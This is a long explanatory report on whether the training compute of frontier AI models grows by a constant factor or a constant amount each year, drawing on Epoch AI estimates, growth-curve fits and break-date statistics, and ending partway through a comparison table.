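# Whether the compute used to train frontier AI models grows by a constant factor or by a constant amount

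## What training compute is, and what the two kinds of growth mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out to train an AI model. During training, the computers run examples through the model, measure its error and adjust its parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) to make the error smaller. The amount of arithmetic this takes has risen enormously. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, lists a vision network from the University of Montreal that took 3.5e14 operations in May 2010. The largest training run known to Epoch AI as of September 2026, for xAI's model Grok 4, took about 5e26, more than a trillion times as many. (The notation 5e26 means 5 followed by 26 zeros.)

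To project that rise into the future, forecasters have to assume how compute will grow. It might grow by a constant factor each year, so that each annual increase is larger than the last, or by a constant amount, so that the annual increases stay the same size. Forecasters usually assume a constant factor. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, puts the growth for frontier models at roughly fourfold to sixfold a year since 2010. It lists the assumption of continuity as one weakness of such extrapolation.

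The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. Chip makers advertise their hardware in FLOP/s, which measures speed in operations per second rather than the total number of operations. Some papers use the petaflop/s-day, the work of a machine that runs at 1e15 FLOP/s for a day, which is about 1e20 FLOP. Others count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, where Epoch counts two, so figures from different papers can differ by a factor of two for the same computation.

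A model's training compute normally means the compute used in its final training run, excluding the experiments that the developer runs beforehand. Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but probably more compute in total when the experiments are included.

### Two ways to estimate it

Developers often do not report training compute, so researchers estimate it. Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez introduced the two standard methods in OpenAI's *AI and Compute* in 2018, as Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recount in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022).

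One method counts the operations from the design of the model and the size of its training data. For a dense language model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every input, the rule is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word, and text used twice in training counts twice. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains where the 6 comes from. In the forward pass, when the model computes its output, each parameter is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. In the backward pass, the computer calculates how the error depends on each layer's weights and on each layer's inputs. Each of these two calculations takes about as much compute as the forward pass, which adds 4 FLOP. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly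 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or 3e23 FLOP.

The rule is approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the institute's database documentation, adds up the operations of the original 2017 Transformer layer by layer and gets 7.0e18 FLOP. The rule gives 9.6e18 for the same model, which has 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens. Most of the gap comes from the model's word embeddings, tables that hold many parameters but require almost no arithmetic. For a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its parameters, the rule counts only the parameters each token uses.

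The other method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × training time

Utilisation is the share of the advertised peak speed that the chips reach in practice. Memory and network delays typically keep it at 30–50% in large training runs. Epoch's worked example is OpenAI's ImageGPT, which took about 2,500 days of work on an Nvidia V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 1.25e14 FLOP/s and a day has 86,400 seconds, so at 30% utilisation the total is 8.1e21 FLOP. Epoch prefers to count operations where it can, because the hardware method usually involves guessing the utilisation and sometimes the number format. The format matters because the same chip runs faster on less precise numbers.

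In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission presumes that a model trained on more than 1e25 FLOP carries systemic risk, and lets providers document their compute by either method, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

The developers of some closed models have disclosed too little for either method to work, so Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from benchmark scores. On models whose compute it already knew, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

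### Epoch AI's database

Much of the research on compute trends draws on Epoch's database of AI models. It began with the 123 milestone systems that Sevilla and colleagues collected, and by 13 June 2026 it held 3,545 models, according to Epoch AI's *Inclusion*. Coverage is best for language and vision models since 2018 and sparse before 2010, with only 215 models from that period.

Epoch calls a model notable if it meets at least one of these criteria: over 5,000 citations, more than a million monthly users, state-of-the-art performance, historical significance, or a high training cost (at least $1 million and at least 1% of the cost of the most expensive model so far). Staff can also add models at their discretion. The criteria have changed over time, and Epoch's May 2024 study of compute growth used a citation threshold of 1,000.

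*Data on AI Models* (Epoch AI, 2025) defines a frontier model as one that was among the ten with the most training compute when it was released. The compute needed to qualify therefore rises as models grow. GPT-3 was the largest model in the world in mid-2020 with 3e23 FLOP, which would not come close to the top ten today. Epoch AI has also used a top-five definition, and changing the definition can change the measured growth rate.

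Each entry carries a confidence label. Epoch expects a "Confident" figure to be right within a factor of 3, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10 and a "Speculative" one within a factor of about 31, in each case with 90% probability. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year, a factor of 3 equals about nine months of growth and a factor of 31 more than two years. Errors of that size hardly matter over the twelve orders of magnitude of growth since 2010, but they matter a good deal over two or three years.

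### The two growth equations

Write C for training compute and t for time in years. Additive, or linear, growth follows

C = a + bt

where a is compute at the start and b is the number of FLOP added each year. Because b stays fixed while C rises, the percentage growth rate falls. A series that starts at 1e25 FLOP and gains 1e25 a year grows by 100% in its first year, 50% in its second and 33% in its third. Growth of this kind does occur in AI. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI looked at how many notable models appear each year, and found that a straight line, rising by three or four models a year, fitted the 2010–2024 counts slightly better than an exponential did. That result concerns the number of models and not their compute.

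Multiplicative, or exponential, growth follows

C = A exp(gt)

where A is compute at the start and g is the continuous growth rate. Each year multiplies compute by the same factor, F = exp(g). The hardware formula gives one reason to expect this form. Compute is a product, so if the number of chips, their speed and the length of training runs each grow by a constant factor, compute does too, and Epoch AI fits an exponential trend to each of the three. But if developers only added a fixed number of identical chips each year, and changed nothing else, compute would grow additively.

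Published growth rates come in several units. Sevilla and colleagues give doubling times and orders of magnitude (OOM, factors of ten) a year. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), which fits one exponential to twelve models from 2012 to 2026, gives a yearly factor of about 3.5. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* offers all three units. The conversions are:

- growth rate: g = ln F
- doubling time in months: 12 × ln 2 / ln F, or about 8.3 / ln F
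- OOM a year: log₁₀ F

| Yearly factor | g | Doubling time | OOM a year | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 0.39 | 21.3 months | 0.17 | Milestone systems, 1952–2010 (Sevilla and colleagues) |
| 2.5× | 0.92 | 9.1 months | 0.40 | Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter (Epoch AI) |
| 3.5× | 1.25 | 6.6 months | 0.54 | Twelve models, 2012–2026 (*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale*) |
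| 5× | 1.61 | 5.2 months | 0.70 | Frontier language models since 2020 (Epoch AI) |
| 11.5× | 2.45 | 3.4 months | 1.06 | Amodei and Hernandez, 2012–2018 (in Sevilla and colleagues) |

Charts of training compute nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps are equal factors. The distance from 1e23 to 1e24 is the same as the distance from 1e24 to 1e25, although the upper step covers ten times as many FLOP. Taking logarithms of the multiplicative equation shows what this does to the curve:

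log₁₀ C = log₁₀ A + (log₁₀ F) × t

Multiplicative growth is a straight line on a log plot, with a slope equal to the growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year. Compute growth described as "linear on a log plot" is therefore multiplicative. Additive growth on the same plot rises steeply at first and then flattens. On an ordinary axis, additive growth is a straight line, while multiplicative growth stays near the bottom for most of its length and then rises steeply. An analyst doesn't have to pick one of these scales in advance, because a family of rescalings called power transforms includes both and allows the data to inform the choice.

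### A worked example

Three models show how far the two equations can diverge. The compute figures are Epoch's estimates, and the calculation is this report's own. GPT-3 took 3e23 FLOP to train and came out in late May 2020. GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP and came out about 33.5 months later, in March 2023. Both equations can fit these two points exactly, so the test is what they predict for February 2025, 23 months after GPT-4, when xAI released Grok 3.

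Compute rose by 1.97e25 FLOP in 33.5 months, or about 7.1e24 FLOP a year. If growth is additive, another 23 months at that pace adds about 1.4e25 FLOP to GPT-4's compute, for a total of about 3.4e25 FLOP. The same rise was 67-fold, or about 4.5-fold a year. If growth is multiplicative, another 23 months at that rate multiplies GPT-4's compute by about 18, for a total of about 3.6e26 FLOP.

| | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | February 2025 |
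|---|---|---|---|
| Additive growth | 3e23 (fitted) | 2e25 (fitted) | 3.4e25 (predicted) |
| Multiplicative growth | 3e23 (fitted) | 2e25 (fitted) | 3.6e26 (predicted) |
| Epoch's estimate | 3e23 | 2e25 | 4.6e26 (Grok 3) |

Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP. The multiplicative prediction is about a fifth too low, and the additive one is too low by a factor of 14. The equations also disagree between the fitted points. For October 2021, halfway from GPT-3 to GPT-4, the additive equation gives 1.0e25 FLOP and the multiplicative one gives 2.4e24. The evidence from this period also supports multiplicative growth. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 at a constant yearly factor and found that several record-setting models of the following years, including PaLM 540B, lay close to that trend.

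The example is weaker than it looks, though. Epoch's documentation uses GPT-4 to illustrate a "Speculative" estimate, because the figure depends on secondhand reports about hardware and training time. If GPT-4 had taken about 2.7e26 FLOP, 14 times the estimate, the additive line would pass through Grok 3 as well. That is within the factor of 31 that the label allows. The Grok 3 estimate has a higher-confidence label, but it relies partly on public statements by xAI and Elon Musk.

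The choice of Grok 3 as the check also matters. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in the same month, and Epoch's low-precision estimate for it is 6.4e25 FLOP, which is closer to the additive prediction than to the multiplicative one. Grok 3 is the fairer comparison for a trend in the largest training runs because it was the larger run. Still, two points and one check can only illustrate how the equations differ, not settle which one training compute follows.

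### The positions

Some researchers describe the growth as a constant factor, as Epoch AI did in 2024 when it recommended 4–5x a year as the summary of recent trends. Others agree that growth is multiplicative but think the factor changes. Sevilla and colleagues divide the history into three eras with different doubling times, and Epoch's 2024 study also found a slowdown at the frontier around 2018. Growth may also be additive already, or become so, but the support for this comes mainly from arguments about limits. Epoch AI expects that once the top laboratories hold a much larger share of the world's AI compute, their growth will depend more directly on how fast the industry can produce chips. That is an argument for slower growth, which is a considerably weaker claim than growth by a constant amount each year.

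## The case that compute grows by a constant factor each year

The constant-factor view goes back to OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), in which Amodei and Hernandez set out the two standard ways of estimating training compute, one based on counting operations and the other on the hardware used. Sevilla and colleagues point out that the post covered only around 15 systems. Amodei and Hernandez chose well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had given enough detail, and they aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three. For AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom, counting operations gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the hardware method gave 0.0058.

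OpenAI's *AI and Compute* fits a straight line to training compute on a log plot, with a doubling time of 3.4 months. The post originally gave 3.5 months, the figure quoted in AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. Compute rose more than 300,000-fold from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system DeepMind published in October 2017. If compute had doubled every two years, as in Moore's law, it would have risen about sevenfold.

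OpenAI attributed most of this growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. From 2012 to 2014, most results used one to eight GPUs, the graphics processors that became the usual chips for training. From 2014 to 2016, large results used 10 to 100. New training methods and specialised chips then allowed still larger training runs.

### The rate that did not last

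OpenAI thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Two months later, Carey (2018) warned in *Interpreting AI compute trends* that experiments growing this fast would soon become unaffordable. OpenAI itself estimated that the hardware for the largest runs cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy, and that the world's entire hardware budget was $1 trillion a year. A $5 million purchase that grew tenfold every year would reach $1 trillion in a little over five years. Better chips would have extended that time only slightly.

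The growth rate fell well before then. OpenAI's figures imply that training AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5e23 FLOP. GPT-3 came out 31 months later. Doubling every 3.4 months, compute would have grown 600-fold in that time, but GPT-3 took only about twice as much as AlphaGo Zero.

The AlphaGo Zero figure is in doubt. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* put the system above 1e23 FLOP, in line with OpenAI's figure, but a later Epoch AI table lists 6.5e20, which would make the rise since AlexNet about 1,400-fold. The evidence for rapid early growth does not depend on AlphaGo Zero alone. The same table lists 6.6e21 FLOP for GNMT, Google's translation system from September 2016, which is 14,000 times AlexNet's compute four years earlier, or growth of about 11x a year.

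In a later addendum, OpenAI extended the data back to 1959 and found that compute doubled roughly every two years until 2012, though it treated these older estimates as accurate only to within an order of magnitude. Even in OpenAI's account, then, the growth rate changed around 2012, so the constant-factor claim is most plausible for the deep learning period alone. Later researchers still described growth in that period as exponential but estimated a lower rate. Sevilla and colleagues found growth of about 4.4x a year from 2010 to 2022, using 98 notable models.

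### Epoch AI's 2024 study

The main evidence for a constant factor comes from a study Epoch AI published in May 2024. By then Epoch had compute estimates for 333 notable models released since 2010, more than three times as many as in 2022. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date and found that compute grew 4.1x a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.7x to 4.6x. Epoch calculated the interval by bootstrapping, or refitting the line to many random resamples of the data.

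The estimated growth rate was therefore still about 4x a year after the dataset had tripled in size. Epoch also fitted a separate trend to models released since February 2022, to check whether growth had changed since its previous study. This gave 4.4x a year, with an interval of 1.5x to 11.8x. That interval is too wide to rule out a large change in either direction, so most of the support for a constant factor comes from the full period.

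Epoch found that the compute used to train frontier models grew 5.3x a year over the whole period, although growth slowed around 2018. It also looked at three companies separately, counting only models that at some point ranked among the company's ten largest.

| Company | Period (to May 2024) | Yearly factor | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | from August 2017 | 5.3x | 2.5x–10.2x |
| Google DeepMind | from July 2012 | 4.9x | 3.8x–6.1x |
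| Meta AI | from July 2015 | 7.1x | 4.8x–10.1x |

All three intervals include 5x. This is useful evidence because a steady trend for the whole field could have come from new companies entering at ever larger scales while each company grew at its own pace. But the company samples are small, and the results depend on which models are included. Including only OpenAI's five flagship GPT models gives a rate of 10.9x a year, with an interval from 4x to nearly 63x.

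### Comparing the exponential with other curves

A good straight-line fit means little until it has been compared with other curves. Epoch tried three alternatives on the notable models. The first was a kinked exponential, whose yearly factor changes once. The second also allowed a sudden jump at the break. The third was a hyperbolic curve, on which the percentage growth rate rises with the level of compute, so that the curve reaches infinity at a finite date.

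Epoch scored each curve with the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), where a lower score is better. The score falls as the fit improves and rises with every extra parameter. It also used cross-validation, fitting each curve to nine tenths of the models and measuring the error on the rest.

| Curve | BIC | Resamples in which it beats the simple exponential | Cross-validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
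| Simple exponential | 1351.9 | – | 3.27 |
| Hyperbolic | 1354.5 | 24% | 3.24 |
| Kinked exponential | 1358.1 | 42% | 3.27 |
| Exponential with a jump | 1361.3 | 46% | 3.28 |

The simple exponential narrowly has the lowest BIC. The hyperbolic curve fits a little better, but the improvement is worth only about 3 points, less than the 5.8 or so that each extra parameter adds to the BIC with 333 models. It came out slightly ahead in cross-validation. The kinked curve and the curve with a jump each won in over 40% of the resamples. A chi-squared test, which compares the fit of two curves, also favoured both over the simple exponential, with p-values of about 0.01. This probably overstates their advantage, because Epoch chose the break date that suited each curve best. The kinked curve has a growth factor of 5.6x a year after December 2018, but its interval extends above 100,000x a year, so it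 is hardly a usable alternative.

Epoch concluded that no alternative is robustly better than the simple exponential and that it could not rule out an acceleration. That seems right, but it does not show that the simple exponential fits best. Among frontier models, the simple exponential scores worse than curves in which growth slows around 2018. For Google DeepMind's top models, the curve with a jump beats the simple exponential by 34 BIC points but does worse in cross-validation, so Epoch kept the simple exponential.

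A modest change in the growth rate is hard to see, partly because compute varies so much between models released at about the same time. In an updated fit to 428 notable models, running to September 2025, Epoch AI found growth of 4.7x a year (4.3x to 5.2x), though the headline on the same page gives 4.4x. Release date accounted for only 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. For example, the language model Falcon-180B came out nine days after PeptideBERT, a small biology model, in 2023 and took nearly 80 million times as much compute.

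Epoch did not include additive growth among the alternatives it tested, so its scores are not evidence against it. The length of the record does provide such evidence. Epoch's table lists AlexNet at 4.7e17 FLOP in September 2012 and Grok 4 at 5e26 in July 2025. An additive growth curve through those two points gives a model of about 2.5e26 FLOP at the midpoint, February 2019, while a multiplicative curve gives one of about 1.5e22. (Epoch did not make this comparison.) The largest model in the table up to that date, the image-recognition network ResNeXt-101 32x48d, used 8.7e21 FLOP, which is far closer to the multiplicative figure.

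The multiplicative figure is too high by a factor of less than two, and the additive one by a factor of almost 30,000. Even with OpenAI's higher estimate for AlphaGo Zero as the record, the additive figure would be more than 1,000 times too high. The multiplicative curve between the two endpoints rises 5.1x a year, close to Epoch's fitted rates. Additive growth might describe the last few years, or the next few, but it can't describe the whole period since 2012.

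### Extrapolating from GPT-3

A growth trend is more convincing if it predicts the compute of later models. Epoch's 2024 study started from GPT-3 and calculated how much compute the largest models would have used by the release dates of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra if growth had been 4x or 5x a year. The first two rows below are Epoch's. The other two extend the calculation to two xAI models released after the study.

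| Model | Release | At 4x a year | At 5x a year | Epoch's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 1e25 | 3e25 | 2e25 |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 4e25 | 8e25 | 5e25 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 2e26 | 6e26 | 4.6e26 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 4e26 | 1.1e27 | 5e26 |

GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra both fall between the two predictions. However, Epoch fitted its growth rates to data through May 2024, which included both models. Two models out of 333 have little effect on the fitted line, but a growth rate fitted to a whole period will tend to match the end of that period. The predictions are retrodictions, as Epoch calls them, rather than ordinary forecasts.

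Epoch then asked what someone with only the data up to June 2020 would have predicted. Until then, training compute had grown 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x a year for frontier models. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at those rates gives about 8e24 to 7e25 FLOP for GPT-4's release date and 2e25 to 3e26 FLOP for Gemini Ultra's. The compute estimates for both models fall inside these ranges, but the second range spans a factor of 15. A forecaster in 2020 would have been right to predict growth by a constant factor, but would have known that factor only roughly.

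The targets are uncertain too. Epoch gives its GPT-4 figure the lowest confidence label. In the AXRP podcast interview *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, Sevilla, Epoch's director, said his team estimated Gemini Ultra's compute by guessing how many chips Google had used and for how long. They made a second estimate from the model's benchmark scores and found that the two roughly agreed. He said the result could be off by a factor of five, which is more than the gap between the 4x and 5x predictions.

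The Grok models are a fairer test, because Epoch had settled on growth of 4–5x per year before either model existed. Both fall within that range, as would Grok 3 under another figure Epoch has given for it, 3.5e26 FLOP. At least one person also predicted a frontier model's training compute years in advance. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, recalled a story about the future that Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in about 2021, in which the best model of 2024 took 5e25 FLOP, the same number Filan had just seen on Epoch's dashboard. A single match could be luck, but Kokotajlo made his prediction without the later data.

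The evidence since July 2025 fits this view less well. As of September 2026, Grok 4 was still the largest training run Epoch knew of. The same extrapolation from GPT-3 reaches 2e27 to 8e27 FLOP by then, which is 4 to 15 times Grok 4's compute. Either the largest runs have fallen behind the trend, or developers have done larger ones without disclosing enough for anyone to estimate them. The second explanation is plausible because the leading companies now publish so little. Sevilla also expected the models companies were testing internally to be perhaps two to four times larger than those they had released.

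### The current figure

On its dashboard, updated on 5 November 2026, Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. The estimate is based on the five largest models, whose trend has risen about 10,000-fold over the period. A separate Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. This interval includes the 2024 study's rates for both notable and frontier models, so two more years of data have not required a revision. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the record-holding models in Epoch's database up to August 2026 and also describes the growth as exponential rather than linear, although a chart of records is not a statistical test.

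The 5x figure is an average over more than five years. It comes from a single line fitted to the whole period, so it will be slow to reflect any change in growth over the last year. The missing estimates for recent models make it slower still.

### A product of growing factors

The hardware formula gives a reason to expect this shape. If utilisation stays the same while the number of chips, their speed and the training time grow exponentially, at continuous rates a, b and c, then

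C = N exp(at) × S exp(bt) × T exp(ct) × u = NSTu exp((a + b + c)t)

where N, S and T are the starting values for chips, speed and time, and u is utilisation. The growth rate of compute is the sum of the separate rates, so the yearly factors multiply.

Epoch AI estimated these rates from 63 frontier models released since 2018, excluding fine-tuned versions of earlier models. The ranges below run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of its bootstrap resamples.

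| | Yearly factor | Range | OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 0.15 |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 0.23 |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 0.18 |
| Chips × speed × time, fitted as one series | 4.27x | 3.58x–4.93x | 0.63 |
| Training compute, measured directly | 4.17x | 3.74x–4.62x | 0.62 |

On a logarithmic scale, about 40% of the growth comes from using more chips, a third from training for longer and the rest from faster chips. Multiplying these three growth rates gives 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch measured directly. The gap arises because Epoch knows the chips for some models and the training time for others, so each rate describes a slightly different set of models. When Epoch multiplied the three values for each model that had all of them and fitted a trend to the results, it got 4.27x a year. The difference between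 that and the direct measurement is not statistically significant.

Utilisation may have risen as well. Epoch AI found growth of about 1.1x a year, but had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the main analysis. The decomposition changes little when it uses the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10, or when the data starts in 2017 or 2019, except that chip speed grows faster (1.6x a year) in the data from 2017.

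Epoch's analysis is weakest in assuming an exponential trend for each factor. Chip speed in particular rises in steps, as one generation of hardware replaces another. When Epoch fitted a step function to chip speed instead, the average yearly growth from start to end did not differ significantly from the smooth trend. This supports the estimated rate but does not establish that the number of chips or the training time will keep growing exponentially, and training time has an obvious limit.

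Training compute is the product of the number of chips, their speed and the training time, so it would grow by a constant amount each year only under specific conditions. If all three factors rose by a fixed amount every year, compute would grow as the cube of time in the long run, which is slower than exponential growth but much faster than linear growth. For compute to grow linearly, either only one factor could grow, as when developers just add the same number of identical chips each year, or growth in the separate factors would have to slow in just the right way.

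Cost data provide a rough check on the measured growth of 5x a year. Epoch's dashboard shows training costs rising 3.5x a year and performance per dollar rising 1.49x a year since 2023. Multiplying these gives compute growth of 5.2x a year, close to the measured rate, although the figures cover different periods.

### Why the trend is so smooth

The formula doesn't explain why companies expand so regularly. Sevilla told AXRP that the question keeps him awake at night, and he offered his answers as guesses. Better hardware accounts for only a small part of the growth. He said that chip efficiency at a fixed numerical precision had improved by about 35% a year over the previous decade, or roughly 0.12 OOM, while training compute grew by 0.6 OOM a year. Longer runs and less precise number formats contribute something, but most of the rest comes from higher spending on training, so the question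 is mainly why that spending has risen so evenly.

One of Sevilla's guesses is that developers have to learn how to train at each new scale. He cited an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who described scaling as something of an art. A company that jumps too far ahead risks an expensive failed run, so it scales up in steps and tests its techniques along the way. This would produce exponential growth if the largest safe step is a fixed multiple of the last run. That seems more natural than a fixed number of FLOP, since an increase of 1e23 FLOP was huge in 2019 and is negligible now, but Sevilla did not offer evidence for it.

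Sevilla's other guess is that companies benefit from waiting. He cited an estimate by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that GPT-2 cost about $100,000 to train in 2019, and that an equivalent model cost Karpathy about $700 to train five years later. A company that spends its whole budget today has nothing left to spend on next year's better methods and cheaper hardware. Sevilla compared this to the sequencing of human DNA, where, as he remembered it, a project that started years later with better technology overtook the original one. This explains why companies don't build the largest possible model at once, but it is less clear that it explains steady growth of 4x or 5x a year, because the value of waiting depends on how fast methods improve and on what competitors do.

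Both guesses depend on spending continuing to grow, and so far it has. Meta, Amazon, Oracle, Google and Microsoft together spent $230 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Much of that money buys chips, and Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total computing capacity from AI chips has grown by about 3.3x a year since 2022. Epoch AI finds that training runs for frontier language models have also become 1.4x longer each year since 2020. A developer that used a constant share of the world's capacity and lengthened its runs at that pace would increase its training compute by about 4.6x a year, for as long as both trends held.

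## The case that growth is multiplicative but its rate changes

No single exponential describes the whole history of training compute. OpenAI's figures show that growth sped up around 2012, and the faster rate lasted only a few years. Some researchers conclude that compute multiplies each year, but by a factor that changes from one period to the next. If they are right, estimates of a constant 4x or 5x a year average over faster and slower periods, and forecasters should give more weight to the latest period.

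### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues published the best-known version of this view in 2022. They sorted their milestone systems into three groups and fitted a separate straight line to each on a log scale.

| Group | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All systems, 1952–2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0–29.3 | 1.5x |
| Regular-scale systems, 2010–2022 | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3–9.0 | 4.3x |
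| Large-scale systems, September 2015–2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7–17.1 | 2.3x |

The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples. In each one, the researchers also multiplied every compute estimate by a random number between 0.5 and 2 to allow for errors in the estimates.

The change around 2010 is well supported. The intervals on either side of it are far apart, although only 19 systems cover the earlier 58 years. Before 2010, training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law, and afterwards it grew much faster. Starting the later period in 2012 instead of 2010 changed Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of the doubling time only from 5.6 to 5.7 months. They chose 2010 because researchers were already training large networks on GPUs before AlexNet made the practice famous.

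The evidence for a separate large-scale era is weaker. The proposed era begins with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015, when a few companies began to train systems with roughly a hundred times more compute than the trend predicted. Sevilla and colleagues picked out these systems by eye, then found a numerical threshold that reproduced their choice. The estimated doubling time doesn't depend much on the threshold, rising from 10.3 to 11.6 months when they lowered it to include 32 systems instead of 20. But the interval for the doubling time of large-scale systems overlaps with the one for regular-scale systems, and they acknowledge that the slower growth might be noise.

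They also considered a simpler account, in which a single trend slowed. Across all 31 systems in their data from AlexNet to DeepMind's game-playing system AlphaZero in December 2017, compute doubled every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. Across the 62 systems after that, it doubled every 4.5 months. They preferred the two-trend account, partly because companies had started giving a few projects far larger budgets than the rest. For example, they cite cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3.

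If a single trend slowed, something was holding back the whole field. If a second trend split off instead, regular-scale systems kept doubling every five to six months after 2016, as they had before, while the largest systems jumped once to a higher level and then grew more slowly. Later studies mostly set this distinction aside and examined whether growth among the largest models had changed.

### Curves with a break, and curves that accelerate

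Four curves appear in these comparisons. Write y for the logarithm of compute, log₁₀ C. The simple exponential is then

y = α + βt

and compute multiplies by 10^β each year. The kinked exponential adds a term that is zero until a break date τ:

y = α + βt + δ × max(0, t − τ)

Compute grows by a factor of 10^β per year before the break and 10^(β+δ) per year after it. Growth slows if δ is negative and speeds up if δ is positive. The two pieces meet at τ, so compute does not jump there. Epoch AI labels this curve "discrete acceleration" in its tables, even where the growth rate falls.

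The discontinuous exponential drops the requirement that the pieces meet:

y = α₁ + β₁t up to τ, and y = α₂ + β₂t after it

Both the level and the growth rate can change at the break. This curve suits a case like AlphaGo's, where companies suddenly start spending far more.

Hyperbolic growth has no break. In a standard form,

dC/dt = kC^(1+ε), which gives C = [εk(T − t)]^(−1/ε)

Here k and ε are positive constants, and T is the date at which the curve reaches infinity. Each halving of the time left before T multiplies compute by the same factor, 2^(1/ε). If ε is very close to zero, the curve is almost exponential.

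### Choosing the break date

Neither the kinked nor the discontinuous curve comes with a date for its break, so the analyst has to find one in the data. The usual guide is the BIC, which *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) gives as

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

where L is the maximised likelihood (how probable the data are under the best-fitting version of the curve), k is the number of estimated parameters and n is the number of data points. For each possible break date, the analyst fits the two pieces, calculates the BIC and keeps the date with the lowest score. Every date uses the same number of parameters, so this amounts to picking the date with the closest fit. Epoch AI followed this procedure but ruled out dates that left fewer than ten models on either side. It then repeated the analysis on 1,000 resamples.

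Searching for the date of a break makes the break look more certain than it is. A standard chi-squared test assumes that the analyst fixed the date before looking at the data. Someone who tries many dates and keeps the best one will often find an apparent break by luck. If each of ten independent dates had a 5% chance of passing the test by accident, at least one would pass about 40% of the time. Neighbouring dates give similar fits, so the actual chance is lower than that, but it is still above 5%. *Regression Kink with an Unknown Threshold* (Hansen, 2017) develops a test for this situation and illustrates it with US economic growth and government debt since 1791. Epoch's published tables give only the standard test.

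The penalty for extra parameters also needs care. The Akaike Information Criterion (AIC), a relative of the BIC, normally adds a penalty of 2 for each parameter, regardless of the sample size. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024), a review of methods for finding breaks, warns that in practice the AIC often leads analysts to find too many. In *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models*, Nakajima and Ninomiya (2025) derived a penalty for each break date of 2 if the line only kinks but 6 if it jumps, so the ordinary AIC penalizes jumps too little. When they applied their version to COVID-19 infections in the United Kingdom, they concluded that some of the jumps in an earlier analysis might not exist. Their derivation assumes that a break exists, so it can't replace a test of whether there is one.

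Epoch seems to have penalized curves with a break more than the formulas require. The kinked curve has two more parameters than the simple exponential, and the discontinuous curve has three more, but Epoch's BIC scores and p-values agree with each other only if it counted three and four extra parameters. Counting one too many for each curve partly offsets the advantage that the search gives these curves.

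### The slowdown among the largest models

In *Scaling AI*, a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2023) used Epoch's data to test whether compute growth had slowed. He kept only models that used at least 10% as much compute as the previous record holder, and compared how well a straight line and a kinked line fit them on a log plot. The kinked line's BIC was better by 32 points, and Lohn counts a difference of 5 to 10 as strong evidence. Using the AIC, he estimated a one-in-fifty-million chance that the straight line was better.

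Those odds come from an AIC difference of about 35 points and compare only these two lines, so they are not the probability that growth was constant. They also treat each model as independent evidence. Large models aren't independent, because developers copy each other's methods, buy the same chips, and often release several versions of a system together. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* treats autocorrelation, the tendency of neighbouring points to lie on the same side of a trend, as a rival explanation for what looks like a break. A BIC difference of 32 is probably large enough that correcting for autocorrelation wouldn't change which line fits better, but the one-in-fifty-million figure shouldn't be taken literally.

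Lohn's selection rule is another weakness, because one exceptionally large model raises the threshold that every later model must meet. Epoch AI therefore considers the rule more sensitive to outliers than its own top ten. In 2024, Epoch ran a similar test on the top ten, excluding AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems that used most of their compute to simulate games.

| Curve | BIC | Cross-validation error | Yearly factor after the break | Break date (interval) |
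|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple exponential | 222.4 | 0.53 | 5.3x throughout | – |
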